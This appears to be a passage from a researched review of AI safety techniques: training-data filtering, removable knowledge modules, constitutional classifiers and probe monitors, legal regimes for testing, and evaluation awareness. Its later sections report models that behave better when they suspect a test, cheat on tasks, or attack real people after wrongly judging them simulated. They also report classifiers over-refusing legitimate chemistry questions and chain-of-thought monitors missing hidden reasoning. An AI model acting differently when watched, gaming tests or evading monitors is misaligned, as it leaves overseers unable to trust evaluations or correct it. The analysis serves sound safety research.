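An evaluator who gives only closed-book tests could approve a model that readily answers questions about a hazardous paper when given the text. If the company later connects the model to a search engine, users will have a more capable system than the one the evaluator tested.

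How much this matters is less clear. The researchers note that anyone who can find a paper with a search tool can also read it without the model's help. Their questions were meant to be trivial for a non-expert with the abstract, so good answers show only reading comprehension. A filtered model would be more worrying if it could combine several papers into a working plan or explain why an experiment had failed. The open-book test measured neither ability, and the model might be bad at both because it lacks the background that an expert brings to a new paper.

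Open-book ability can be useful to developers who keep their weights private. They could train one filtered model and let only trusted users connect it to a database of sensitive research.

### Recognising danger in an unfamiliar subject

A model trained on filtered data might help with a dangerous laboratory step because it lacks the knowledge to recognise where the step leads. *Deep Ignorance* can't show whether this happens, because the researchers did not train their models to follow instructions or refuse requests.

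Rathi and Radford came closer to measuring it. They trained their models to refuse medical questions and answer others, then tested them on new questions of both kinds. The model trained without medical tokens refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, and was not noticeably more likely to refuse other questions. The model trained without medical documents refused other questions almost as often as medical ones.

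So filtering does not necessarily make a model harder to control, and careful filtering may make it easier. Similarly, probes could distinguish medical from other tokens almost as well in filtered models as in the unfiltered one, and this gap shrank as the models grew.

Rathi and Radford suggest that the filtered models had learned to refuse whatever looked unfamiliar. That is enough to refuse a whole subject, but not to judge which questions within it are dangerous. Probes trained to distinguish neurology from infectious disease did poorly on the filtered models.

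If a developer removes virology from a model's training data, users might still ask it 1,000 virology questions, 10 of them dangerous. If all 1,000 look equally unfamiliar, the model can't tell which are dangerous. It can refuse them all, including the 990 harmless ones, or answer them all, including the 10 dangerous ones. That might be acceptable in a public chatbot, but it would be useless in a monitor that has to decide which virology questions a human should review.

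A disguised request may be even harder for a filtered model to recognise as dangerous. A dangerous laboratory step phrased as coursework can consist entirely of words the model has seen many times, so the model can't rely on unfamiliar wording to detect it. Rathi and Radford tested common health questions, but not disguised requests or prompts containing hazardous documents. Their results are the closest evidence on whether filtering makes a model more likely to help with dangerous requests it doesn't recognise, but they don't settle the question.

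### Do facts and tendencies respond differently?

Filtering worked in biology, which seems to conflict with the research on toxicity, where models that had read some toxic text were often easier to correct. O'Brien and colleagues propose that the two kinds of removal work differently. Scientific knowledge is precise and comes from a small share of the training documents, so a model that never reads them can't reproduce it. A tendency such as being abusive or trying to comply with harmful requests doesn't require precise knowledge, and a model may need to understand such behaviour to avoid it.

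To check this, they attacked models from *Safety Pretraining*, whose developers had filtered out generally harmful text. The filtered models did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than the unfiltered ones, and prompts containing a few examples also overcame them. Orgad and colleagues' pruning experiments fit the distinction too, since their method could isolate how models produce harmful answers but not how they recall facts.

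Filtering training data reduces toxic behaviour in a model that hasn't been corrected in other ways. The strictest filter in Longpre and colleagues' experiments roughly halved toxic output. But filtering doesn't seem to provide lasting resistance to people who want to bring the behaviour back.

The comparison is also uneven because the biology tests measured whether a model knew certain facts, while the toxicity tests measured what it wrote or whether it could recognise abuse. Filtering could leave a model with a lasting ignorance of virology and also make it worse at recognising a dangerous virology request.

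Another explanation is Rathi and Radford's account of unfamiliar words. Medicine has its own vocabulary, so a filter can make the whole subject look strange to a model, whereas insults are mostly made of common words that also appear in harmless text. If vocabulary is the important difference, filtering should leave a model bad at recognising dangerous facts expressed in everyday language, even though they are facts. A team could test this by filtering both toxicity and a technical subject from the same model's training data, then applying the same attacks and recognition tests to each.

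Some abilities fit neither category. Hacking requires facts about particular software, but it also draws on general programming skill, which a developer wants to keep. The results from Moonshot, described below, suggest that filtering has much less effect on an ability like this.

### Storing the knowledge in a removable part

A developer that uses unlearning still has the original model to offer approved users, but one that filters the training data would have to train a second, unfiltered model, which would be extremely expensive. Several groups have instead tried to confine hazardous knowledge to one part of a single model, so that the developer can remove that part from the public version and keep it in a restricted one.

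With *selective gradient masking*, pretraining on text about a chosen subject adjusts only a designated set of weights, which the developer can later delete. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) tested the method by removing biology knowledge from a model trained on Wikipedia. For the same loss of other knowledge, the method removed more biology than filtering did. It was also less affected by mislabeled articles, which matters because no filter labels everything correctly.

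Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, gave each layer of a model a large core network and several small modules, one for each sensitive subject. The layer's output is

output = Σ mᵢ Eᵢ(h)

where h is the activations entering the layer, Eᵢ is the core network or one of the modules, and mᵢ is 1 if that part is switched on and 0 if it is off. The core is always on. To make a version without virology, the developer sets the virology module's m to 0 in every layer.

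When the model trains on virology text, both the core and the virology module process it. Training always adjusts the module but adjusts the core only some of the time (half the time in the main experiment). With the module switched off, the model has therefore still learned from virology papers, but in practice it behaved much like one that hadn't. An 800-million-parameter model with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language matched models trained separately on filtered data, in both the knowledge it kept and the knowledge it lost. One training run replaced five and used about a fifth of the compute.

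The model also resisted retraining better than models treated with unlearning did. But the researchers used only about half a million tokens for this test, compared with 300 million in *Deep Ignorance*. They expect a more determined attacker to recover some of the knowledge.

Both methods require training a model from scratch. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) adapted the idea to existing models. Their method, REX, works on mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer contains many small networks called experts and a router sends each token to a few of them.

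REX finds the experts that hazardous text uses more than ordinary text does, and copies them. During further training, hazardous text adjusts only the copies, and the model processes ordinary text without them. The hazardous knowledge in the original experts gradually fades because nothing in the training reinforces it. The developer then deletes the copies and applies a light version of RMU to remove any remaining hazardous knowledge.

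Jin and colleagues compared REX with nine unlearning methods in Qwen3.5, which originally scored 83.2% on WMDP biology. The table shows REX and RMU, the best of the nine on this measure, before and after fine-tuning on 250 million tokens of ordinary data.

| Method | Biology score after removal | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 44.1% | 78.3% |
| REX | 32.4% | 42.8% |

REX did much better, but Jin and colleagues put the removable experts back before the fine-tuning and took them out again afterwards, so those experts could absorb hazardous knowledge that came back. This is a realistic test of what a developer can do before release, but it doesn't show how the public version would hold up if someone downloaded it and trained it on hazardous text without those experts.

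An even cheaper option is to keep the knowledge in the model and control when the model uses it. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) trains a model to answer hazardous questions only when its reply starts with a special marker, which the company's software can add but a user can't. This might suit a company that keeps its weights private, but anyone with a copy of the weights could add the marker.

These designs are useful for oversight because they keep dangerous knowledge out of the public model while leaving it available to evaluators and the developer. An evaluator can compare the two versions, as with an unlearned model whose original the developer has kept. The developer could also use the full version to monitor the public one. But a model with the dangerous knowledge still exists, and the removable part might be especially worth stealing.

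### What developers do in practice

Rathi and Radford report that most leading developers use at least basic data filtering for safety. They also cite the 2025 Anthropic study mentioned earlier as evidence that filtering can robustly suppress weapons-related knowledge. However, outsiders often have little information about the filtering. O'Brien and colleagues reviewed leading developers' disclosures and found that none had given precise details of what they removed, how much, or how they checked the result.

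The Chinese company Moonshot was more open about Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model it announced in October 2026. It removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data before releasing the weights, and also tested a version trained without those cuts. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the version without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks on Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws, compared with 81% for the released model and 33.3% for the earlier Kimi K3.

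According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), Moonshot did not set out to teach the model to hack. The ability grew as the company scaled up training on a broad mixture of material, which included some security data and exercises. Removing the security data and exercises doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement since K3. The released model is still very good at hacking. Moonshot kept the general programming tasks, which probably supported much of the remaining skill.

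K3.1 Pro had also learned the material before Moonshot made the cuts. Moonshot's site, Kimi, describes it as a post-trained version of K3, so the cuts came after the original pretraining. They might have had more effect if Moonshot had made them from the beginning. Even then, they would have done little to stop an attacker who could choose another model, since DeepSeek's open V4.1-Flash scored 85.7% on the same test.

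These cuts also affect defenders, who may need to exploit a flaw to show that it is serious. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), Moonshot argues that open models help organisations secure their own software, including older systems that get little attention. The 9.5-point drop measures how much worse the model became at exploiting flaws. Maier reports no separate test of finding or fixing them, so the loss to defenders could be larger or smaller.

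Moonshot could reduce that cost by offering the stronger version to security teams it has vetted. It already trained one for the comparison.

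## What does a safety classifier need to know?

A company that removes hazardous knowledge from its chatbot may still need that knowledge in the safety classifier that screens the chatbot's conversations. Anthropic built its classifiers by generating dangerous answers with a model that does not refuse harmful requests, then training other models to recognise those answers.

### From written rules to a classifier

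*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) starts with a "constitution", written rules about what users may and may not discuss. The published example, on chemical weapons, forbids help with acquiring, producing or delivering the most tightly controlled chemicals, and permits subjects such as household products, cooking and school chemistry.

Next, a "helpful-only" model, trained to follow instructions but not to refuse harmful ones, writes questions on the topics in both lists, along with harmful and harmless answers. Another model discards accidental refusals. The researchers then make more examples by translating and rewording the existing ones and adding known jailbreaks to them. They also mix in harmless conversations from contractors.

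Finally, they fine-tune two classifiers on this material. One reads the user's request. The other reads the chatbot's reply as it appears, so it can stop the reply halfway through. After each token, it estimates the probability p that the complete reply will be harmful. During training, its penalty at each token is

−log p if the reply is harmful, or −log(1 − p) if it is harmless

An estimate of 0.9 therefore costs about 0.1 if the reply is harmful and 2.3 if it is harmless.

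Adding examples based on the harmless rules improved detection by over 40%, probably because the classifier could learn the boundary between harmless and harmful more precisely.

This method moves hazardous knowledge without eliminating it. The helpful-only model needs the knowledge to write realistic answers, and the classifiers learn from those answers. The classifier that reads replies also learns to predict the text of its training examples, so its weights may store some of their content. The researchers needed the knowledge again to measure their results, because they graded replies against key points from the helpful-only model's answers. A developer could filter the chatbot's own training data and keep the other models and the examples private, but would then have to protect them from theft.

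In the main automated test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 14% of attempts to extract information about chemical weapons without classifiers and over 95% with them. These attempts used methods that the classifiers had not been trained on. In a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. They increased the compute needed to run the chatbot by 23.7%.

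The 95% is impressive mainly because the refusal rate stayed low. An earlier prototype had refused about 44% of ordinary traffic.

### False alarms in a million conversations

Suppose a company screens a million conversations, of which only 100 are hazardous, with a classifier that has 95% recall.

| False positive rate | Hazardous conversations flagged | Harmless conversations flagged | Share of flags that are right |
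|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 95 | about 5,000 | 1.9% |
| 0.05% | 95 | about 500 | 16% |
| 0.0095% | 95 | about 95 | 50% |

In general, if h is the share of conversations that are hazardous, r the recall and f the false positive rate, then

share of flags that are right = rh / (rh + f(1 − h))

Better recall would hardly increase the share of flags that are correct. Even if the first classifier caught all 100 hazardous conversations, only 2.0% of its flags would be correct. Reducing the false positive rate helps much more, because nearly all the conversations are harmless.

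How much this matters depends on what the company does with a flag. If it blocks the reply automatically, 1 harmless conversation in 200 gets a refusal, which many companies would accept. If a person spends five minutes on each flagged conversation, the first classifier creates about 425 hours of work and the second about 50. A reviewer who sees more than 50 false alarms for every real one may also stop reading carefully.

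A real company wouldn't know how many hazardous conversations there were, so it would have to estimate recall from test cases, which may not resemble what dangerous users write.

### Reading the request with the reply

Anthropic's successor system gives the monitor more context and uses much less computing power. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared four systems, with computing power measured relative to the first.

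| System | Computing cost | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for requests and replies | 100 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both together | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a probe and classifier combined | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The researchers tested the last system on a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. They compared its refusal rate of 0.05% with the 2025 system's 0.38%, but their own version of the older design refused only 0.073%. Most of the improvement therefore came before the changes in this table, and the system that uses the least compute refused slightly more than the two before it.

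A classifier given only a chatbot's reply may lack the information needed to interpret it. If a user has told the chatbot to call certain chemicals "food flavourings", the reply may look like a cooking recipe. A classifier that is also given the user's messages has that instruction as well.

Testers tried to get each system to answer most of a set of dangerous questions in detail. They found 13 ways to do this in 695,000 attempts against the first system and 2 ways in 226,000 attempts against the second, which is less than half the rate. But if the two systems were equally good, chance alone would favour the second by this much about a quarter of the time. The second system also used a larger model to read replies, so the extra context may not explain the whole improvement.

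All three later systems read requests and replies together. Testers found 8 such methods against them in about 993,000 attempts, again less than half the original rate. This makes chance a less likely explanation, although the later systems also differed in other ways.

### Cheap monitors and expensive ones

The last system saves money by screening every conversation with a probe on Claude's own activations. Claude already computes these activations while writing its reply, so the probe adds almost no computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate 4-billion-parameter classifier would need about 8 billion.

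The probe has to judge a reply before it is complete, but each training example has only one label. Suppose two replies begin with the same harmless paragraph and only one goes on to give dangerous instructions. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a probability of 50% throughout the shared paragraph. To avoid this, the researchers average the probe's scores over 16 tokens and give each averaged score z a weight in the training penalty:

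weight of score t = e^(zₜ) / Σ e^(z)

If the scores at three points are −2, −1 and 3, their weights are about 1%, 2% and 98%. The penalty then depends mostly on the passage that looks most dangerous, and the probe can treat the opening as harmless.

The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier, and the system combines their scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

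If the probe gives 2 and the classifier gives −3, the combined score is −0.25. This corresponds to a 44% probability of harm, compared with 88% from the probe's score alone. Whether the system blocks the reply depends on the company's threshold. Combining the scores works well because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes Google's method, in which a probe refers a conversation to a larger model when its score is close to the threshold, so only the uncertain cases are referred rather than all the suspicious ones. According to *Exstill* (2026), a paper about AI chips that reviews such systems, this method refers about 8% of traffic, is more accurate than the larger model alone, and costs roughly a fiftieth as much to run. Beyond a certain point, referring more cases increased the errors. The differences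 between versions were small compared with the uncertainty in the results.

Cunningham and colleagues note that OpenAI first uses a fast classifier to decide whether a conversation is about biology. A second model, which uses more compute, then checks the conversation for danger. *Exstill* reports that OpenAI sometimes runs its slower monitor in the background to avoid delaying the reply.

In these designs, the stronger monitor receives only a small part of the traffic. If the first stage sends 90 of the 100 hazardous conversations in the invented example to the second, even a perfect second stage will miss the other 10.

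A probe also depends on what the acting model has learned. If a developer filters hazardous biology from a chatbot's training data, a probe on that chatbot has to work with the filtered model's activations. Rathi and Radford's probes had trouble telling one branch of medicine from another in filtered models. A separate classifier avoids this problem if the developer builds it from an unfiltered model.

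### Telling dangerous science from ordinary science

A small model can often recognise a biology question from its vocabulary, but deciding whether the question is dangerous requires more knowledge. Suppose two people ask how to grow different viruses in cells. The methods may be almost the same, but one virus might be a harmless laboratory strain and the other a serious threat. A classifier that can't tell which virus is dangerous has to flag both questions or neither.

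The 2025 classifiers showed this weakness in chemistry, wrongly flagging 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad academic test, but 26% of those in GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. Sharma and colleagues suggest that the classifiers lacked the expertise to judge complex technical material. Larger classifiers generally made fewer of these mistakes at the same recall, which supports this explanation. But the researchers compared them at only 20% recall, so the benefit of size might differ in a classifier that has to catch nearly all harmful content.

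A low average error rate can hide errors concentrated on a few people. In the invented example, a false positive rate of 0.05% across a million conversations gives about 500 false alarms. If 1,000 of those conversations were graduate-level chemistry questions and the classifier wrongly flagged 26% of them, they would account for more than half of the false alarms. Chemists would then find the classifier far more obstructive than most users would.

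The classifiers wrongly blocked ordinary users' chemistry questions less often than exam questions, but more often than other traffic. In a set of 1,000 harmless chemistry conversations, the chatbot itself refused 3.6% and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%, about nine times the 0.38 percentage points they added in general traffic. The probe in the 2026 system also flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did. Anthropic gives some users access to models without these restrictions, which could spare legitimate researchers many of the false alarms.

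Sharma and colleagues also fine-tuned a base model, a safety-trained model and a helpful-only model on the same examples, and the base model made the best classifier. They suggest that safety training teaches a model a notion of harm that can conflict with the written rules. For example, a safety-trained model may treat every discussion of explosives as harmful, although these rules cover only chemical weapons.

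This comparison did not test how training the starting model on hazardous documents affects the classifier. Longpre and colleagues tested this for toxic text and found that filtering somewhat weakened the model's ability to identify it. A similar test for biology could use the matched filtered and unfiltered models from *Deep Ignorance*. Researchers would fine-tune both on the same constitution-based examples and compare their errors on advanced questions, including dangerous steps phrased as coursework. If the examples taught the filtered model everything it had missed, developers could filter the base model without weakening the monitor.

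### Hiding identity words from abuse classifiers

Developers have sometimes deliberately withheld information from monitors. For example, classifiers for online abuse often treated words such as "gay" as signs of an insult, and one proposed remedy was to hide those words from the classifier.

In *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, Dixon, Li and colleagues (2018) traced the problem to the training data. In comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, "gay" appeared in 3% of toxic comments but only 0.5% of comments overall, so the classifier had seen the word mostly in hostile comments. The researchers added harmless text containing such words, rather than hiding the words from the classifier, and this reduced the bias with little effect on overall accuracy.

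In *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, Garg, Perot and colleagues (2019) tested "blindness", a method that replaces every word on a list of identity terms with the same placeholder. Without it, a classifier could rate "Some people are gay" as toxic and "Some people are straight" as harmless. The placeholder made the two sentences identical, so the classifier had to give them the same score, and overall accuracy did not fall.

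Blinding a classifier to identity words also removes useful information, as Garg and colleagues recognised. "That's so gay" is usually an insult, while "that's so straight" usually isn't. Suppose a website receives 100 comments of this form, of which 40 are insults that use "gay" and 60 are harmless and use other identity words. If nothing else distinguishes them, a blinded classifier must treat all 100 alike, so it either flags the 60 harmless comments or misses the 40 insults. Its accuracy across all comments may barely change, because few of them need the hidden word to be classified correctly.

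A blinded classifier can still use proxies, such as other words that tend to accompany a group's name. The method also has no effect on terms the developer forgot to list.

Garg and colleagues trained a classifier to respond similarly when one identity term replaced another, which made its scores more equal without hiding the terms from it. Kennedy, Jin and colleagues (2020), in *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation*, instead trained a classifier to give more weight to the words around a group's name. It produced fewer false alarms on unfamiliar text and was at least as good at detecting hate speech in the original data. Like the extra examples that Dixon and colleagues added, this training helps a classifier learn when a word is part of an insult.

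In a 2026 audit, Stranisci and colleagues found that filters still flag a good deal of harmless text about minorities. To measure this, an auditor has to know which group each text mentions, just as a lending auditor has to know applicants' race.

### A classifier for nuclear secrets

Sometimes the people building a monitor aren't allowed to see what it should detect. Anthropic faced this problem with nuclear weapons, because much of the relevant knowledge is classified. The US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the Department of Energy, has that knowledge but could not freely read Anthropic users' conversations.

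NNSA experts began testing Claude in a top secret environment in April 2024, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). After a year of tests, they gave Anthropic a list of signs that distinguish worrying conversations about weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. Anthropic says the NNSA wrote the list at a classification level that allowed the company to use it.

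Anthropic turned the list into a classifier and tested it on invented prompts, which protected users' privacy. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that there were more than 300 prompts. The NNSA checked the classifier's scores against the correct labels, and Anthropic refined the classifier in response.

The classifier detected 94.8% of the worrying prompts, flagged none of the harmless ones and was right 96.2% of the time overall. These figures imply that about a quarter of the prompts were harmless, which is only about 80 if there were about 300 in total. A classifier that wrongly flagged 3% of harmless nuclear conversations would still have about a 1 in 11 chance of flagging none in a sample of 80. The test is therefore weak evidence of how many false alarms to expect in real use.

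When Anthropic ran the classifier on part of Claude's traffic, it produced false alarms. Events in the Middle East had led many people to ask about nuclear weapons, and the classifier wrongly flagged some of these conversations as misuse attempts. A second program, which summarises several flagged conversations together, correctly identified them as discussions of the news. Here too, the monitor with more context was more accurate. The classifier also caught dangerous prompts from Anthropic's own testers, who did not know it was running.

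Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reported the classifier's launch on 21 August 2025. Anthropic called it an experimental addition to its safeguards and planned to share the method with other developers through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. Anthropic listed the classifier's development among their past projects in a later announcement about working with the Energy Department.

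The arrangement let both sides keep their secrets, but it limited what each could check. Anthropic couldn't know whether the NNSA had left an important sign off the list because it was too sensitive. The NNSA could confirm the labels on invented prompts but couldn't look through real conversations for dangerous ones the classifier had missed.

### Testing for images that are illegal to make

Invented prompts are less useful for finding out whether an image model can produce child sexual abuse material. The direct test is to ask the model for such an image, but if the model produces one, the tester has made something illegal. Removing abuse images from the training data doesn't prove that the model can't produce them, because it might combine things it learned separately.

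British law forbids making or possessing these images, including AI-generated ones. In *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies*, Hanson (2025) gave the government's reason for changing the rules on testing: "Developers cannot identify when safeguards fail or verify the effectiveness of any interventions." Because criminals can ignore the ban, it has restricted people trying to prevent abuse more than those committing it.

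The *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which received Royal Assent on 29 April 2026, offers a way round this. Section 111 allows the Secretary of State to make regulations that give authorised testers a defence against prosecution. Testers could then check whether someone has adapted a tool to create illegal material, or whether an ordinary tool can create it. The government's first draft covered only child abuse image generators, according to a UK Parliament memorandum. The final version also covers other material, including extreme pornography, intimate images and manuals on abusing children.

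The regulations may include conditions for each authorisation, fees, and penalties for testers who break the rules. In Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025), a minister gives assurances that Parliament would have to approve the regulations and that testing would have strict safeguards. These limits make sense because a broad exemption could give offenders an excuse for possessing the images.

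The two sections on testing came into force on 29 June 2026, but they only create the power to make regulations. A tester has no defence under them until the Secretary of State makes the regulations and authorises that person. The published text of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* still lists a related offence as not yet in force. That offence, making or possessing an AI tool designed to create child abuse images, carries up to five years in prison. It has its own defences for crime prevention, the intelligence services and the regulator Ofcom, but other organisations may need the testing defence to possess such a tool lawfully.

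The Act doesn't require every developer to use the new power. Baroness Kidron and three other peers proposed amendments requiring online services, including language models, to assess whether people could use them to make child abuse images. The section on image-generators that Parliament passed contains no such duty.

The need for testing has grown quickly. The Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that finds and removes abuse material, identified 3,443 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025, according to the government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*. That is an increase of 26,385%, which implies about 13 videos the year before.

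The factsheet also describes a monitor that can detect abuse images without showing them to the person using it. British police keep a restricted database of millions of known files. Border officers can scan a traveller's phone against it in about 15 seconds and get an alert if there is a match. The scan finds only images already in the database, so it would miss a new AI-generated one.

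## Should a model know that it may be tested?

A tester learns more from a safety test if the model can't recognise it as a test. If the developer withholds information about testing only from that model, the people and tools overseeing it still have everything they need, so the model's ignorance could make oversight easier.

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it may be in a test rather than in real use. Apollo Research (2026), which evaluates AI models, warns that a model capable of deception could use this awareness to appear harmless in tests and then behave differently once released. Apollo's definition includes the change in behaviour, but separating recognition from behaviour is useful because a model can recognise a test without acting differently.

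### A test that measures the wrong rate

Suppose a company's model sometimes deletes records of its own mistakes. It does this in 1% of cases when it suspects a test and in 10% when it does not. It suspects a test in 90% of test cases and 20% of real ones. Then

rate in the test = 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 10% = 1.9%

rate in real use = 0.2 × 1% + 0.8 × 10% = 8.2%

The company expects 19 incidents in every 1,000 tasks and gets 82. More tests of the same kind would only make its 1.9% estimate more precise.

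The gap is the product of two differences:

gap = (0.9 − 0.2) × (10% − 1%) = 6.3 percentage points

It disappears if the model is equally suspicious in tests and in real use, or if suspicion doesn't affect its behavior. The table holds the 1% and 10% rates fixed and varies only the suspicion.

| How suspicious the model is | Suspects a test, in tests | Suspects a test, in real use | Test measures | Real rate |
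|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 90% | 20% | 1.9% | 8.2% |
| Equally suspicious in both | 20% | 20% | 8.2% | 8.2% |
| Never suspicious | 0% | 0% | 10% | 10% |
| Always suspicious | 100% | 100% | 1% | 1% |

A model that no longer suspects it is being tested gives accurate test results, but it also behaves worse in real use than it did when that suspicion restrained it. Removing this suspicion therefore helps the company only if the company acts on the results, by correcting the model or delaying its release.

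A model that treats every situation as a possible test behaves well only until it detects a reliable sign that nobody is checking. Before then, it looks ideal because it behaves well everywhere.

The company could also calculate the 10% figure from its existing tests if it knew when the model had suspected a test. In 1,000 test cases, the model would misbehave in 9 of the 900 where it suspected a test and 10 of the 100 where it did not. The company needs a record of which cases made the model suspicious to separate the two groups, just as the lending auditor needs to know each applicant's race.

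### How often models suspect a test

Models sometimes write in their chain of thought that they might be in a test. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reads this reasoning when it tests models before release, but its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening. In 96% of cases in one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the research. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading its chain of thought.

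If in 96% of cases the model considers that it might be in a test, setting those cases aside leaves only 40 in every 1,000, and those may be unusual in other ways. But a model can consider that possibility without believing it or acting on it. The figure also doesn't measure how often the model has the same thought in real use, so it doesn't show how far the test results are from real behaviour.

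Anthropic's own audits try to connect a model's awareness of being tested to its behaviour. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), an investigator with tools for reading the model's internal states reviews each transcript, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that this awareness seems connected to a specific choice the model made. The share of transcripts scoring 6 or more was 43% for Mythos 5.2, 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

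Cheema finds Anthropic's wording confusing and complains that the company gives little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, awareness changed the model's behaviour. This is a serious omission, because the 43% could include both cases where the model avoided a crime because it suspected a trap and cases where it committed the crime because it thought nobody involved was real.

Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of their US counterparts within a few months. For example, DeepSeek's V4 Pro wrote in its reasoning that its scenario was probably fictional.

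These counts may also be too low where they rely on what a model writes. AISI found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems without writing out any working, including some that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models in the study was about 6 minutes. Recognising a staged scenario probably takes less reasoning than a 40-minute problem, so a chain of thought that never mentions a test is weak evidence that the model hasn't noticed one.

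### When suspicion changes behaviour

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) measured how telling a model that it is in a test affects cheating. The task offered an obvious opportunity to cheat, and in one version the model was told, in an added line, that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. With that line, Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, barely changed, from 57% to 53%.

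The experiment took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. The comparison covers one task and one added line, chosen because it had looked the most telling in earlier work. But Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary programming task with an exploitable flaw, after hardly cheating in most of peralice's purpose-built traps. A developer who used only the traps would have overestimated the model's honesty.

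OpenAI found a gap in the opposite direction, with all six models it compared doing worse in safety tests than in similar situations from real use (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026, *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*). In both settings, an agent working on a long task met a warning, restriction or obstacle and had to decide how to respond.

Telling the agent that someone was evaluating it made no significant difference, but telling it the purpose of the test made a large one. A correct description moved the results in the opposite direction from an incorrect one. The gap was largest in the models that most often stated a wrong guess about the purpose.

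The results of the two experiments may be compatible. Peralice's added line told the model that the benchmark measured behaviour, which hinted at the benchmark's purpose as well as warning that it was a test. Different models may also respond differently, as the two versions of Fable did.

If suspicion makes a model behave worse, a test can overstate how often it behaves badly in real use. With the 1% and 10% swapped in the invented example, the rate would be 9.1% in the test and 2.8% in real use. The company might then hold back a model that was safer than its results suggested, or spend months correcting a fault that users would rarely encounter.

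A model can also suspect a test when it isn't in one, or misjudge where the test ends. During an AISI cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 attempted an attack on real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in simulation (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). The model often concluded, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

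A model that doubts whether anyone is real may take less care, which weakens the case for a model that always suspects a test. Testers also can't dismiss bad behaviour on the grounds that the model thought it was in a simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence. The model might also mistake real use for a simulation, and its stated reason may be only an excuse.

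### Suppressing awareness during a test

A tester with access to a model's activations can try to stop it from recognising a test while the test runs. Anthropic did this for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and described the results in the model's system card, the document a developer publishes about a model's abilities and safety tests. When its researchers suppressed internal signals associated with recognising a test, the model misbehaved more in some cases, which suggests that awareness of being tested had made its results misleadingly good.

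The researcher weakens a pattern of activations that distinguishes tests from real use, using a method like the one for neutralising race in a hiring model. If this removed all suspicion in the invented example, the measured rate would rise from 1.9% to 10%. This is higher than the true rate of 8.2% because the released model is still sometimes suspicious.

Suppression has an advantage over removing the knowledge permanently. The developer doesn't have to change the model that people will use, and can run the same test with and without suppression to see what difference awareness makes.

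The main objection is that suppressing a model's awareness of being tested may affect more than that awareness. Suppose a test gives the model a chance to blackmail an executive. The scenario looks both staged and morally dangerous, and the model may represent both features with some of the same activations. Weakening those activations could make the model less careful, and it would then misbehave more often even if suspecting a test had never affected its behaviour.

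Researchers can check whether suppressing a model's awareness of testing has other effects by applying the same suppression to real conversations in which the model shows no sign of suspecting a test. If the model misbehaves more there too, the suppression has removed something besides that awareness. Researchers can also disturb the activations by the same amount in random directions to see how much of the effect comes from general damage to the model.

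If the model's behavior does not change, the result is ambiguous as well. The model may represent the same suspicion in a second form that the researchers missed, or the suppression may have disrupted the model too much for it to carry out a harmful plan. These checks all require access to the model's internals. Apollo Research argues that outside evaluators should have this access, since otherwise only the developer can run the checks.

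### Removing text about AI from training

Filtering the training data would make a model's ignorance last longer. A developer might remove text about AI to hide how people test and monitor AI systems. Another reason to remove it is that a model may learn from stories and research papers to predict that AIs deceive people and resist shutdown, and then behave that way itself. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment.

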